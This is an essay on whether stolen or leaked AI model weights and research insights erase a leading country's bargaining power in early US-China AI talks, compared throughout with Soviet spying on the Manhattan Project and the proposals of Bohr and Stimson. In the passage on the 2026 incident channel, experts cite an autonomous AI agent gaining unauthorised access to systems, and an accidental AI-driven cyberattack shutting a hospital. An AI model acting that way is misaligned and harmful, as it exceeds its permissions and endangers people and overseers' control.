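# Whether leaked AI algorithms and model weights remove the bargaining value of early talks with a rival

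## The objection that stolen secrets leave nothing to negotiate with

A government that leads in a powerful new technology may have to decide whether to talk to its rival about controlling that technology before it is mature. A recurring objection to such early talks is that if the rival has already obtained the leader's secrets through spying or imitation, the leader has nothing left to bargain with. The best-known example concerns the atomic bomb, and the objection has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States leads and China follows closely.

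In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach Moscow about the bomb before anyone had used it, and in September 1945 the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, also proposed approaching Moscow directly. Neither proposal became policy. Soviet spies were already inside the Manhattan Project, and sceptics have argued ever since that Bohr and Stimson wanted to bargain with something Stalin already had.

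The AI version starts from a similar fear. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story by Alexandra Alper, reports his warning that China could wipe out the American lead with a single click by stealing the weights of an advanced model. Few successful thefts of this kind are public, and Khanna asked the companies to list every known attempt and describe their defences. His request concerned security, not diplomacy, but anyone who doubts the value of talking to Beijing can use his warning as a premise for the objection.

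### Models, weights and research ideas

An AI model of the kind Khanna has in mind is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other examples through the model, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The finished weights and the code that runs them make up a working model. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes weights as massive matrices, or tables of numbers, stored in data centres. So Khanna fears the theft of a file, and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place.

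Training and running a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, also takes compute, or computing power, mostly from specialised chips. Developers can build more capable models by using more compute or by using it more efficiently. An algorithmic insight is a research idea that yields more capability from the same compute. One published example is the Chinchilla scaling laws, which developers can use to decide how large a model to build and how much data to train it on for a given amount of compute.

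Stolen weights give the thief one model as it was when stolen, while a stolen algorithmic insight improves every model the thief trains afterwards. A researcher can also pass on an insight in conversation, without transferring any files.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor among the American firms that use Chinese open-weight models. A rival can also learn from a model whose weights are private through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This requires only enough access to ask the model questions and collect its answers. According to Alper, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies distilling their models.

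### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the leakage objection runs:

1. The rival already has the leader's secrets, or soon will.
2. The leader's bargaining power in early talks rests on those secrets.
3. Nobody pays for what they already have.
4. So early engagement has no bargaining value.

Bargaining value is how much a party's assets improve the terms it can get. Steps 1 to 3 lead to step 4 if step 1 covers all the secrets that matter and step 2 means that the leader's power rests on those secrets alone.

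American officials and witnesses have asserted the first premise with growing confidence. A joint report in November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to the select committee in April 2026, put Chinese frontier capabilities about seven months behind American ones and said that people should increasingly view Chinese successes in the context of a state-backed campaign of theft. These statements do not establish the premise. Extracting capabilities from a model is different from holding its weights or knowing how its developer trained it. If Chinese laboratories are still seven months behind, either they lack some of the secrets or the secrets alone do not close the gap.

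The objection relies a good deal on the words "or soon will" in premise 1. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, which grades how strong an attacker a laboratory can keep from its weights. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed the report and added that Reuters could not verify it. If the report is right, a capable state might be able to steal the weights. But if the rival will not have a secret until next year, its holder has a reason to bargain now, before the secret loses its value. The "soon" half of premise 1 therefore counts against delay at least as much as against talks. An early approach would come too late only if the rival already had the secrets.

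Premise 3 is nearly a truism about goods for sale. It applies to a negotiation between states only if premise 2 is true and the secrets were what was for sale.

The objection therefore has a strong form, that leaks erase the bargaining value of early talks, and a weak form, that leaks reduce it. The strong form fails if the rival still lacks one important secret, or if the leader has one useful asset that is not a secret. The weak form is much harder to refute, because almost any leak helps the rival somewhat. Someone who accepts only the weak form should expect worse terms from talks, and perhaps should hurry, but has no reason yet to avoid talking.

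### Worse terms and a smaller deal

Even if the strong form of the objection were sound, a leak could destroy bargaining value without reducing the joint gain from a deal. Bargaining value concerns which side gets the better of the deal. Joint gain is what both sides together gain from having a deal rather than none.

Suppose each side has a fallback, which is what it can expect without a deal. The leader's fallback is *a*, the rival's is *b*, and *T* is the total they can share if they agree. The joint gain from a deal is *T* − *a* − *b*. A common rule in bargaining theory gives each side its fallback plus half of the joint gain, so the leader gets (*T* + *a* − *b*)/2. The leader's share therefore depends on the difference between the two fallbacks, while the joint gain depends on their sum. The figures below are invented, with *T* fixed at 12.

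| Situation | Leader without a deal | Rival without a deal | Joint gain | Leader with a deal | Rival with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps its secrets | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Rival obtains the secrets | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Rival obtains them and the race grows more dangerous | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Between the first and second rows, the leak lowers the leader's payoff from a deal by 2 points, the full bargaining value of its secrets. But in the second row the leader still does better with a deal (6) than without one (4). In the third row the race is more dangerous, which leaves both sides worse off without a deal than in the second row. The leader now gains 3 points from agreeing, compared with 2 when its secrets were safe.

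The model leaves out the possibility that the leader meant to offer some of the knowledge itself, such as a share in its research in return for inspections. In that case a leak also shrinks *T*, and joint gain falls with it. The model also assumes that both sides keep the deal. If either can cheat with little penalty, *T* was never available, and the problem with early engagement has little to do with who holds which secrets.

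### Aschenbrenner's case for guarding the lead

That second worry is central for Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the influential essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to confer a decisive military advantage, and he thinks a lead of only months could be enough. He argues that this lead will one day secure a deal, so the United States must stop the leaks, but he does not argue that leaks make talks pointless.

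*Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, argues that both model weights and algorithmic insights need protection. Its author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, writes that weights will matter enormously once models can automate AI research, but that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then a leading model, would not have helped China much without the recipe behind them. He argues that algorithmic insights need protection first, because the laboratories are already producing the important ones. He estimates that these insights make compute about three times as efficient each year, and that American insights, if kept secret, could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he estimates that American restrictions on chip exports raise the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold. On these numbers, two years of leaked research would give back far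 more than the export controls take away. The numbers are his extrapolations, though, and they assume that American laboratories would otherwise stay years ahead.

Some of Leopold Aschenbrenner's critics doubt that China could use stolen secrets. They say that large training runs depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and cannot easily write down. *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on the rivalry with China, answers that Chinese laboratories already have the engineering skill, and that the remaining recipe could be explained in a one-hour call. He also expects China to make enough adequate chips and to build power stations faster than the United States can. Premise 2 looks so strong to him because he sees little besides the secrets that would keep America ahead.

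Aschenbrenner cites a wartime precedent for secrecy. In 1940 Enrico Fermi, pressed by his fellow physicist Leo Szilard, withheld his measurements on graphite, a material that can slow neutrons in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe then made a mistaken measurement and had no published figure to check it against, and the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner calls a decisive wrong path. But this secret was kept from Germany, while the leakage objection draws on the case of the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the American project.

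Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because of the risk of breakout, in which a party to the treaty secretly races ahead and gains an overwhelming advantage before anyone can respond. He argues that the arms control of the 1980s was stable because it left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a cheat gained little by building some more. With AI, a few months' head start could be decisive. He would offer China a deal later, once it is clear that the United States will win. China would receive a guarantee of non-interference and a share in the peaceful benefits, and would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. He compares this to the nuclear bargain, in which countries received help with civilian atomic energy in return for a non-proliferation regime.

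So Aschenbrenner would reject early engagement even if nothing had leaked, since his breakout argument does not depend on stolen secrets. The late deal he proposes, however, depends heavily on keeping the secrets. If they leak, the United States never reaches the clear victory from which it would offer terms. His own account of a close race also weakens his conclusion. He writes that a lead of only a month or two would force both countries through the most dangerous period with no room for caution. This is the case in the third row of the table, where a leak weakens the American bargaining position and also raises what both countries would gain from restraint. He could reply that they would gain nothing if neither trusted the other to keep an agreement. This is his main disagreement with the advocates of early talks, and it depends on whether anyone can verify an agreement, which is only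 partly a question of who holds the secrets.

Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. The seven-month gap in Mahmood's testimony suggests that China has not caught up, but it is shorter than the lead of one to two years that he wanted. The size of the gap cannot settle whether the breakthroughs leaked. In *IV. The Project*, a later chapter, Aschenbrenner argues that no private company could withstand an all-out Chinese effort to steal weights, and that security alone is enough reason to bring the work under a government project.

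### Talks that were never about secrets

Other writers reject premise 2. They think the purpose of talking early is to agree on what counts as a dangerous incident, who calls whom, and what neither side will do, and a rival cannot get such an agreement by spying.

The September 2026 arrangement between Washington and Beijing is of this kind. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that President Trump does not want to share the American lead, but that the two governments agreed to continue talks and set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. The experts it interviewed did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for a notification would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution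 gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Either government would want to hear about such incidents whether or not it had the other's model weights.

Leaks can still affect such talks indirectly, by making a rival more confident that it can catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. A rival that expects to catch up has a better fallback if talks fail, so it will agree to less restraint. This weak form of the objection would hold even if American negotiators had never meant to trade any secrets. McGuire also thought that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence between them.

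Mark Brakel, in a reply to Aschenbrenner that the Future of Life Institute republished, argues that a cooperative strategy towards China would serve the American national interest much better than an adversarial one. One of his reasons is that nobody may be able to control the most advanced AI. If he is right about that, winning the race is a poor fallback for the winner too. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* disputes a proposal that great powers should enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack each other's projects, and offers an alternative based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. A rival that has stolen algorithms or model weights would still need to negotiate for such assurances, though it may doubt them.

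*Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition* goes further and suggests that leaks could help. If both countries spy on each other enough, neither could gain a decisive lead, and each would know roughly what the other is doing without a treaty. Governments that have already lost perfect secrecy may also be more willing to accept data centres that the other side can check. The essay offers this idea as a conjecture and concedes that such a balance is not exactly stable.

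## What Soviet spies obtained and what the early proposals offered

Whether Stalin already had the secret depends on the date and on whether "the secret" means the bomb project's existence or the bomb's design. Bohr pressed his case in the spring and summer of 1944, and Stimson pressed his in September 1945. Between those dates, Soviet intelligence went from knowing that the Americans were working on a bomb to having a fairly detailed description of one working design.

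### What Moscow learned between 1941 and 1945

The leaks began in London, where a British committee code-named MAUD concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was practical. *The Bomb and the Special Relationship* (Kimball 2007) dates Stalin's knowledge of the British research to September of that year. In April 1942 Stalin's deputy, Vyacheslav Molotov, received a file of secret reports on the British work, according to *The Power of Fission* (Shinnick 2012), a student paper that relies heavily on David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Stalin approved only a small project, which he did not expect to produce a bomb before the war ended.

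Around the same time, the physicist Georgy Florov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear physics, and he wrote to Stalin about it. According to *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II*, Stalin had doubted his spies' reports until he read Florov's letter. Szilard had persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing, which kept Fermi's graphite figures from the Germans, but the gap also let Florov infer, without any stolen information, that the Americans were hiding something.

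In a 1994 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Thomas Powers drew on Soviet documents to rebut a memoir that accused Bohr, Fermi, Szilard and Robert Oppenheimer of spying. Soviet scientists received no material from inside the American project before the middle of 1943. The physicist Philip Morrison judged that the first batch was only a list of report titles with some abstracts, most of them apparently from the Chicago laboratory. Fermi achieved the first chain reaction there in December 1942, but three months later the Soviet scientists closest to the spies still thought he was in New York. As late as December 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, did not know of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb.

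Kimball writes that Roosevelt knew by September 1943 at the latest that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. Powers's evidence indicates that the spies had obtained very little by then.

That changed in 1945, when Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had gone to Los Alamos with the British team, gave his Soviet courier detailed reports on the plutonium bomb. They covered implosion, in which explosives packed around a sphere of plutonium squeeze it until it detonates. Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, independently supplied information on the same method. He was about nineteen when he approached Soviet intelligence in autumn 1944. Kurchatov had evidently not seen Hall's first reports by December 1944, even if they had reached Moscow by then. The public learned Hall's name only in the 1990s, from Soviet cables that American codebreakers had deciphered. Lesser sources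 included David Greenglass, a technician at Los Alamos, and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada who handed over a small sample of enriched uranium.

According to Shinnick, Soviet leaders suspected for a time that their spies' reports were a German decoy. In January 1946 Stalin was still telling Kurchatov to check the intelligence himself, because rival services routinely planted false information. Soviet scientists therefore had to repeat many measurements before relying on them, which reduced the time that the stolen results saved.

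### The time saved and the shortage of uranium

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, in August 1949. Estimates of the time that espionage saved are usually between one and two years, the range also associated with Holloway's history. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) gives about two years, "according to some estimates". By these estimates, Soviet scientists without espionage would have had a bomb in 1950 or 1951. Nobody can check this directly, because it compares the real programme with one that never existed, and the time saved depends on what was limiting the real programme.

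For much of the time, a shortage of uranium held the Soviet program back. Plutonium does not occur in usable amounts in nature, so reactors have to make it from uranium. Kurchatov's group first needed tens of tons of pure uranium for an experimental reactor, which ran in December 1946. It then needed a much larger production reactor, which started up in June 1948, and a chemical plant to extract the plutonium. Fuchs could describe such installations to his courier, but the Soviet Union still had to build them. In 1945 Soviet teams searching Germany found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide, and the weapon designer Yuli Khariton later recalled Kurchatov saying that this find had saved about a year. If so, it saved roughly as much time as the lower estimate for all the spying.

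General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, had counted on this shortage. He believed that the Soviet Union had almost no good uranium ore, and in 1944 the American and British governments set up a joint trust to buy up the world's rich ore, especially from the Belgian Congo. The Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control* records that in 1945 he expected the Soviets to need twenty years to develop atomic weapons, and the bomb to give the United States a long-term military and diplomatic advantage.

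He was right that rich ore was scarce, but he wrongly assumed that the Soviet state would not use poor ore or take other countries' mines. It mined low-grade deposits in Central Asia, used forced labour on a large scale, and took control of mines in occupied Germany and in Czechoslovakia. The secret police immediately put the German mines under their own guard. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov not to waste effort on small-scale work and promised him the utmost help. The shortage slowed the project, but the United States had four years instead of twenty. American export controls on advanced chips are meant to slow Chinese AI laboratories today in a similar way.

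Other American forecasts had been closer. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime scientific research, and James Conant, his colleague at the National Defense Research Committee, thought the Soviets could have a bomb in three or four years. A year later the experts who advised Stimson gave a range of four to twenty years for a Soviet bomb built without American help. An unaided Soviet bomb in 1951 would have been near the short end of that range. The theft moved the date forward, but by far fewer years than Groves's error about ore had added to his forecast.

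### What Bohr wanted Roosevelt to tell Stalin

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and British officials told him about the bomb project when he reached England. Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later explained Bohr's thinking in lectures that The New York Review of Books printed in abridged form. Bohr was certain that the wartime alliance would not survive the peace as things stood, and he expected an arms race of unprecedented scale. He wanted Roosevelt, or someone with Roosevelt's authority, to discuss this with Stalin before the bomb was finished. Any public explanation would come only after the two governments had reached some understanding and the bomb had proved to be real.

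In the spring of 1944, Bohr collected a letter from the Soviet embassy in London. It was from Peter Kapitsa, a physicist he knew well, inviting him to come and work in Russia. Bohr concluded that the Russians were interested in practical nuclear problems, and he wrote his memorandum of 3 July 1944 with this in mind. A sceptic's claim that Moscow already knew something would therefore not have surprised him.

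*Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), an open letter, quotes the main passages of Bohr's earlier proposal. He had warned that without timely agreement on controlling the new materials, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage, however great. He proposed offering every nation a part in the industrial use of atomic energy in return for cooperation on far-reaching control measures, but he did not offer bomb designs. In a passage Oppenheimer quotes, Bohr argued that governments could be sure of one another's sincerity only once they began to discuss the concessions each would make. This was an early version of what theorists now call a costly signal.

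Bohr's plan required major concessions from Stalin. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, Bohr wrote that effective control would require full access to scientific discoveries and the opening of every major technical enterprise, industrial as well as military, to international control. Oppenheimer thought Bohr understood how far out of character this would be for the Soviet government. Bohr hoped that an early and friendly invitation might change that character. If the plan had a weak point, it was that it depended on the Soviet government agreeing to such openness, which would have been just as doubtful without Soviet espionage.

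Churchill met Bohr in May 1944, spent much of the meeting quarrelling with his scientific adviser, and gave Bohr no encouragement. Roosevelt was much warmer in August. But in September, at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park, the two leaders initialled an aide-mémoire that rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" about the project with a view to an international agreement, and called for the utmost secrecy. Churchill later enclosed a copy in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, at Stimson's request. The aide-mémoire also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities, in a clause that appears in Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*.

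Oppenheimer pointed out that Bohr had not suggested informing the world. Kimball, who thinks the two leaders were wrong, still repeats the misreading when he describes Bohr as pleading with them to disclose the atomic secret to the world.

Roosevelt knew of the spying, but he probably had not reached the leakage objection on his own. Two leaders who thought the secret had gone would have had little reason to insist on keeping it, as they did in the aide-mémoire. Kimball considers several explanations, including that Roosevelt wanted to keep up an appearance of secrecy so that Stalin would not demand access, and that he did not want to boast about an untested weapon. Kimball also raises a serious practical difficulty. Telling the Soviets about the bomb but refusing them the details would not have calmed Stalin's suspicions, and it could have started an open quarrel. Bohr would presumably have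 answered that the quarrel was coming anyway and would be worse later.

Bush and Conant accepted part of the leakage objection but drew the opposite conclusion. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, they told Stimson in September 1944 that the secret could not last long in a free country. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush (1944) was also dismayed that Roosevelt had settled postwar atomic relations with Churchill without consulting his advisers. He feared that an Anglo-American monopoly might provoke the Soviets into an extraordinary secret effort. He and Conant proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international organisation with unimpeded access to laboratories, factories and military sites everywhere. Neither Bush nor Stimson sent the proposal to Roosevelt.

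### Silence, and the remark at Potsdam

Another of Bohr's arguments makes the leak a reason to talk. If the rival knows nothing of the project, silence does the leader little harm until the weapon appears. But a rival who knows of the project also knows that his ally is building a decisive weapon and hiding it from him, and every month of silence confirms it. Shinnick summarises Bohr as arguing that Stalin had to come into the discussion early if he was to believe that his allies were not conspiring against him. Bohr added in the March 1945 memorandum that an approach made after "competitive efforts" had reached an advanced stage might look like an attempt at coercion, to which no great nation would submit.

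The argument depends only on the first and easiest leak, the news that a project exists, which Moscow had from 1941. Whether Fuchs had yet described implosion does not affect it.

Several American officials came to hold a similar view. On 4 July 1945 Stimson told British and American colleagues that if the allied leaders said nothing about the bomb at the Potsdam conference, its use soon afterwards might seriously damage frankness among the three allies. The Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up in May to advise on atomic policy, had already recommended that President Truman, Roosevelt's successor, tell Stalin about the weapon. It added that Truman might suggest future talks to make the bomb "an aid to peace".

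On 24 July, eight days after the first successful test, Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He said nothing about later discussions. Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan. Gordin's *How Much Did Stalin Know?* collects the accounts of what followed. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, concluded that Stalin had not grasped the importance of the news. Truman still insisted in 1959 that Stalin had known no more about the bomb than "the man in the moon".

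The Soviet accounts are very different. Molotov said that he and Stalin understood at once what Truman meant, and that Truman seemed to want to shock them. But Molotov also remembered standing beside the two leaders, and no other witness saw him there. Marshal Zhukov, the Red Army's leading commander, thought Truman was attempting political blackmail. Zhukov wrote that Stalin said that evening that they would have to talk to Kurchatov about speeding up the work. The day after the bombing of Hiroshima, Molotov told the American ambassador, with something like a smirk, that Americans could keep a secret when they wanted to.

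Gordin concludes that Truman seems to have accelerated the Soviet programme. This fits Bohr's prediction but does not cleanly test it, because Truman did break the silence at Potsdam, though barely, after a successful bomb test and shortly before using the weapon. Stalin may have reacted to the concealment or to the news that the bomb worked. After Hiroshima he reportedly told Kurchatov that the balance of power had been destroyed, which concerns American strength more than bad faith. The bomb would have upset the balance even if the Americans had told him everything in 1944. Potsdam is better evidence for Bohr's view on timing. Bohr had said in March that a late approach would look like coercion, and Zhukov saw it that way.

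### The offers of September 1945

In a paper he gave Truman at Potsdam, Stimson had advised going slowly on disclosure and exploring how the American head start, and the Russian wish to take part, could be used to change the Soviet system. By September he had given this up. In the letter accompanying his memorandum of 11 September (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*), he wrote, without mentioning spies, that demanding internal reform as a condition for sharing would cause so much resentment that reform would become less likely.

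The memorandum itself proposed a direct American approach to Moscow, backed by Britain, with these possible terms:

- The United States would stop improving and making bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same.
- It would impound its existing bombs if all three governments agreed that none would use one without the consent of the others.
- The three might share the benefits of later commercial and humanitarian uses of atomic energy.

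Stimson thought it mattered far more that the Soviets be willing partners once they learned the secrets of production than whether they took four years or twenty to learn them. He conceded that an early approach was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might get them into production a little sooner, but he thought it riskier to keep negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip." For leverage, he relied on the world's knowledge that American initiative and productive capacity had made the bomb, an advantage the Soviets could not remove by copying documents.

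The cabinet discussed the matter on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. According to the brief notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), he said there was no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, answered as though Stimson had proposed handing over the bomb. He asked whether the United States should give everything and receive nothing, and the attorney general agreed with him that the country should keep its big stick. Truman clarified that he was thinking of exchanging only scientific knowledge, not industrial knowledge.

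The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* calls the cabinet unenthusiastic, but the notes show that six of those present agreed with Stimson outright, and others wanted a delay of some months or further study. The discussion had turned to sharing information, as the department's history also observes, while the core of Stimson's plan was an approach to Moscow. A few days later the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret* relayed a New York Times report that the cabinet had debated a proposal by Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, to reveal the secret of the atomic bomb to Russia. So critics of early talks twice mistook an offer to negotiate for an offer to hand over the secret, at Hyde Park in 1944 and again in 1945. The leakage objection makes the same mistake by assuming that the secret was what the Americans had to bargain with.

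Robert Patterson, who supported Stimson and succeeded him, wrote to Truman after the meeting that Stimson's recommendations did not include revealing the secret procedures for making bombs (*Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*). Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, also supported Stimson but went further in some respects. According to an archive's summary of his memorandum (*Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*), he called secrecy futile and dangerous and proposed a gradual exchange of scientific information. He also wanted both sides to renounce further weapons development, with enough inspection for each to trust the other. Stimson's September memorandum did not make inspection a condition. Acheson added that the first approach should disclose nothing substantial beyond what was already public.

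Much about the bomb project was already public. Days after Hiroshima, the American government released the Smyth report, a detailed account of the project, partly to show its scientists what they had to keep secret. In November 1945 the Soviet physicist Yakov Terletsky went to Copenhagen to question Bohr for the secret police. Bohr told Western intelligence beforehand, kept his answers general and gave Terletsky a copy of the report. Powers notes that the New York Times had printed the whole text three months earlier.

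Bush set out a plan in November at Byrnes's request. First, all nations would open their laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, they would exchange practical information, for example on industrial uses, and build up an inspection system. Finally, they would agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. Byrnes asked what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves replied that it should keep making bomb material, then at a suitable point in the negotiations announce that it would make no more bombs and would store the material as bars for future power stations. Unlike Stimson, Bush wanted to take the plan to the United Nations. The American, British and Canadian leaders adopted the substance of his plan that month, and the direct approach to Moscow lapsed.

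The table compares what Soviet spies and readers had with what these proposals would have put on offer.

| | Moscow in August 1944 | Moscow in September 1945 | The proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the project | Knew from 1941 | Public knowledge | Bohr wanted Roosevelt to tell Stalin |
| General science | Had British reports and some American abstracts | Could read much of it in the Smyth report | Bush, Conant and Acheson favoured exchange |
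| Bomb designs and production methods | Had very little | Had one design in detail | Patterson and Truman ruled them out |
| Halt to bomb-making, custody of bombs, inspection | Could get only by agreement | Could get only by agreement | Stimson offered the halt and custody, Acheson a halt with inspection |

The first premise of the leakage objection, that the rival has the secrets, was mostly false when Bohr wrote and partly true when Stimson did. The second premise, that the leader's bargaining power depends on those secrets, does not fit what either man meant to offer. The leaks most reduced the value of offering to share general science, though by the autumn of 1945 the American government had published more of that science than Fuchs had needed to steal.

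Byrnes did believe that the bomb gave ordinary bargaining power. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) recounts that when Szilard came to argue for international control in 1945, Byrnes told him that having the bomb would make the Russians more manageable. Byrnes tried to use this leverage at the London conference of foreign ministers in September, while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb. Molotov asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, the conference made little progress, and Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon. Molotov may have been bolder because he knew how far Soviet scientists had come. A leak could have lowered the bomb's bargaining value in this way, but nobody has shown that it did.

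### Would Stalin have refused anyway?

The stronger case against Bohr and Stimson is that Stalin would have built a bomb whatever the Americans offered. He approved a project in 1942, before American secrecy had offended him and before the United States had used the weapon. Kapitsa, who withdrew from the Soviet programme after quarrelling with Beria, the secret police chief in charge of it, said decades later that once the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union had to have it too. When Byrnes went to Moscow at the end of 1945, he feared that the Russians would ask him how to make one, and Oppenheimer noticed that they were much less eager to discuss the subject than he was. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control, including its inspections.

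None of this depends on espionage. If Stalin would have refused every offer, the talks would have failed even with no spies at Los Alamos and the American secrets intact. In the bargaining model of the previous section, the two sides could not have obtained the joint gain, so it would hardly have mattered which had the stronger bargaining position.

Stalin's position may have been less fixed in 1944. His project was small, his scientists were telling him that a bomb would take ten to twenty years, and his government did not quite trust the intelligence. He ordered a bomb built in the shortest possible time only after Hiroshima. His refusal in 1946 is weak evidence of how he would have answered an earlier offer, because the plan he rejected came after the bomb had been used and would have let the United States keep its weapons while other countries submitted to inspection. However, Bohr would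 have asked for even more openness than that plan did, from a ruler who imprisoned his own physicists.

Stimson's terms would have been easier for Stalin to accept, but also easier to cheat on. The United States would have locked up its bombs, while the Soviet Union, which had none, would have promised not to use any. The Soviet government could have signed and gained time by continuing to work in secret, without giving anything up. The leak weakens the case for the deal because Fuchs's reports could have helped the Soviets finish a bomb sooner, which made any agreement without inspection riskier for the Americans than Stimson knew.

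### Gouzenko and the politics of sharing

On 5 September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that exposed a spy ring in Canada that included Nunn May. Canadian officials alerted Washington within days, and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, told Truman about the case in person on 30 September. The case became public in February 1946.

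Truman's language hardened just after King's visit. On 3 October he asked Congress to support international arrangements to renounce the bomb, but named only Britain and Canada for the first discussions. He also said in the message that the theory behind the bomb was already widely known, which Time's *International Heads Up* picked out as the most important point. Five days later he told reporters that the United States would not share the engineering details with anyone.

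Gouzenko's defection may have contributed to the change, but Truman had already drawn the line between science and industrial knowledge at the cabinet meeting, whose notes do not mention the defection. In polls in late September, before the public had heard of any spy ring, some 70 per cent of Americans and more than 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned objected to sharing atomic secrets with other nations.

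The effect is clearer in 1946. News of the Canadian ring strengthened those in Congress who wanted tight control of atomic information, and the McMahon Act of that August cut off even Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Proof of theft made Americans guard the remaining secrets harder and trust Moscow less, whereas the leakage objection implies that they should have valued those secrets less. A leak can wreck early engagement this way even if it doesn't reduce what the leader has to offer, because the voters and legislators who must approve a deal take the spying as proof that the other side will break it. Nunn May gave an odd account of his own part, saying he had stopped meeting his Soviet contacts because official publication and the prospect of international control had made secret dealing inappropriate.

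Some gaps in this history will probably never be filled. Truman, Stalin and the Soviet interpreter left no transcript of their exchange at Potsdam. Roosevelt knew of the spies but did not explain why he still chose secrecy, and he did not show any of his advisers the Hyde Park agreement. The archives cannot show how Stalin would have answered a private approach in 1944, because neither Roosevelt nor Churchill made one.

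## What a leader brings to early talks and which parts a leak removes

A leader may bring four assets to talks with a rival: secrets it could give away, a lead that lets it manage without a deal, control of inputs the rival needs, and a believable promise of restraint. A leak affects each of these differently. The second premise of the leakage objection, that a leader's bargaining power rests on its secrets, overlooks the other three assets. Klaus Fuchs, for example, could give his courier a description of the plutonium bomb, but not the American stockpile or the American government's power to stop adding to it.

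### The four assets

When Bush, Conant and Acheson proposed exchanging science with other countries, they were thinking of knowledge as something the leader could give. The third premise, that nobody makes concessions for what they already have, is nearly right for this asset, since a leak cuts the value of the offer to whatever the rival still lacks. The rival usually still lacks something, because a stolen report may be a plant and the thief often has nobody to question about it. Stalin made Kurchatov check the intelligence for that reason. American scientists who answered questions openly could have saved Kurchatov's group some of that work, if Stalin had trusted them more than his own spies. The leader also loses less by sharing after a leak, because giving the rival what it already has does little further harm.

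Being ahead helps the leader in talks even if it never offers to share anything, because the further ahead it is, the less it needs a deal. A leak narrows the lead only to the extent that missing knowledge was holding the rival back. The Soviet Union, for example, still had to find uranium and build reactors after Fuchs's reports arrived.

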